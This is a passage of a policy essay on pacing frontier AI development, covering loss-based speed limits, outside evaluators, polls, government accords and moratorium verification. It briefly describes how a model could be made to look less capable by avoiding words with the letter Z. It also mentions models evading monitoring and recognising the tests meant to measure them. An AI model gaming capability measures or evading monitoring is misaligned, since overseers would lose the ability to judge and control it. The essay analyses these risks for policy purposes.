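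Under Anthropic's April wording, a model crosses that threshold if it doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. METR estimates that AI may be about doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, so a model might already have crossed the threshold, although the two figures may not use the same baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether one has from a redacted report, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

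### Speed limits

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that safeguards alone were not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

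Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This is one of the few proposals that directly compare the technology's progress with people's ability to control it.

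Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but objected that the measure misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. According to the figures he used, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, which scored 127.

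Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. And they could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose that 1 word in 300 contains a z, and that such a model gives each of these words a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. Its average loss rises by

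ln(10⁸)/300 ≈ 0.06,

which makes its perplexity, another way of expressing loss, about 6% worse. The model would look less advanced and be almost as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be better than nothing, as one part of a larger set of rules.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a company would have to estimate them with tests that its models might recognise.

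In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who would judge readiness rather than to the standard they would use. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed rules for the race. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but argues that a company in that position should not decide what pace is safe. Outside evaluators partly answer this objection if they can publish their findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams. METR's redacted report shows that the value of such access depends heavily on its terms, including what evaluators may publish.

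### What the company rules leave out

Company rules mostly measure whether a model is safe enough, which is only one of the things people mean by readiness. They cover weapons, sabotage, loss of control and very fast AI research. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other effects on society elsewhere. A model could therefore meet every requirement even if courts had no way to assign blame for its actions and schools did not know what to teach.

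Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that making models safer can't close this gap. If AI replaces most workers, or a government uses it to watch everybody, the system may be working as its owner intended. People might adapt to some of this, but only with much more time.

Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is a judgment on behalf of the whole world, and neither a capability test nor an auditor can show that the world agrees with it.

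### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both main parties said too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban anything. In a poll published with its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute asked a more direct question and found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence given such proof with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree once somebody claimed to have the proof. None of these questions covered what people would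 give up for a slower pace, such as an earlier cure for a disease.

American polls are also weak evidence of whether Ord's standard is met, because Americans are only about 4% of humanity. A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. India and China alone have over a third of the world's population. A worldwide vote might therefore go differently from an American one, and campaigners who rely on public consent have to accept that the public might give it.

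### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly let the companies set the standard. California, New York and the European Union now expect leading developers to publish their rules for managing catastrophic risks, but give them a lot of freedom over how strict those rules are.

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

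On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. These are rules for building AI rather than a test of whether to go ahead. The demand for human control could become such a test, but only if governments agreed how to tell when people were losing control.

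Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The think tank IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy, since it could mean many measures, but agrees that some preparation makes sense now. A government can build the means to slow AI down before it decides whether to use them.

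### Would a ban ever end?

A requirement that nobody can meet is in effect a permanent ban. The early moratorium on DNA splicing ended because biologists could study the danger and agree on precautions. Others have lasted much longer than planned. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, with a review due by 1990, and the halt is still in force.

Ord accepts that a moratorium might last a long time. He thinks it could even get easier to maintain as people became used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence, which will not reassure anyone who fears a permanent ban. A fairer design would state beforehand who will judge readiness, what evidence would persuade them, and when they must review their decision. The judges might still refuse every time. The requirement would be serving its purpose if they refused because most people did not want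 superintelligence. But if no possible evidence could satisfy them, it would have failed, and humanity would remain exposed to any other dangers that superintelligence could have removed.

### Would rivals comply?

A country that waits until it is ready may lose to one that doesn't. Keep The Future Human concedes that no participant in the race can safely stop alone, but argues that winning isn't safe either, because a government that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power would have a strong reason to attack first. Ord makes the same argument about the United States and China, and expects both to take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing systems. This danger gives them a reason to agree to stop only if their leaders believe that superintelligence would be that powerful. A leader who expects AI to be more like electricity has much less reason to stop.

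Countries would also need to check on each other. Ord's example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut up bombers and left the pieces where the other side could see them from above. For AI, he suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or each side destroying an equal amount of computing power. He admits that verification may prove impossible, but complains that many people who call it impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

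Arms control has also failed without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Inspectors could check only part of AI development, because a large data centre is hard to hide but a researcher can keep a better training method in their head.

Ord therefore hopes partly to change what researchers are willing to do. A century ago, many intellectuals expected people to breed or engineer better humans as soon as they knew how. Scientists now have some of the means, but very few want to use them, so nobody has to inspect every laboratory. Ord would like researchers to be just as unwilling to build AI models whose reasoning people cannot read. Most current models reason in ordinary language, which lets developers look for signs of bad intentions.

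Norms like this can be powerful, but the one against human cloning is easy to keep because hardly anyone stands to gain much from cloning. Norms also get broken, as in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison. The norm against such editing survived, but a norm against superintelligence might not survive even one violation.

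### Who pays for the delay?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many people who are now ill could die in the same way during a long moratorium.

The strength of this objection depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 0.75 percent of humanity dies each year, so even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut that risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If it cut the risk by less, more people would die on balance, at least if future generations don't count. People who want a delay should therefore explain to the sick what they will do with the time.

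A narrow requirement would also do less harm than a broad one. If it applied only to superintelligence, researchers could keep using weaker AI to look for cures, and patients would lose only the extra benefit of superintelligence, though some of them would die without it. Doctors often let a dying patient try an experimental drug because she accepts the risk for herself, but with superintelligence she would be accepting the risk for everyone else too.
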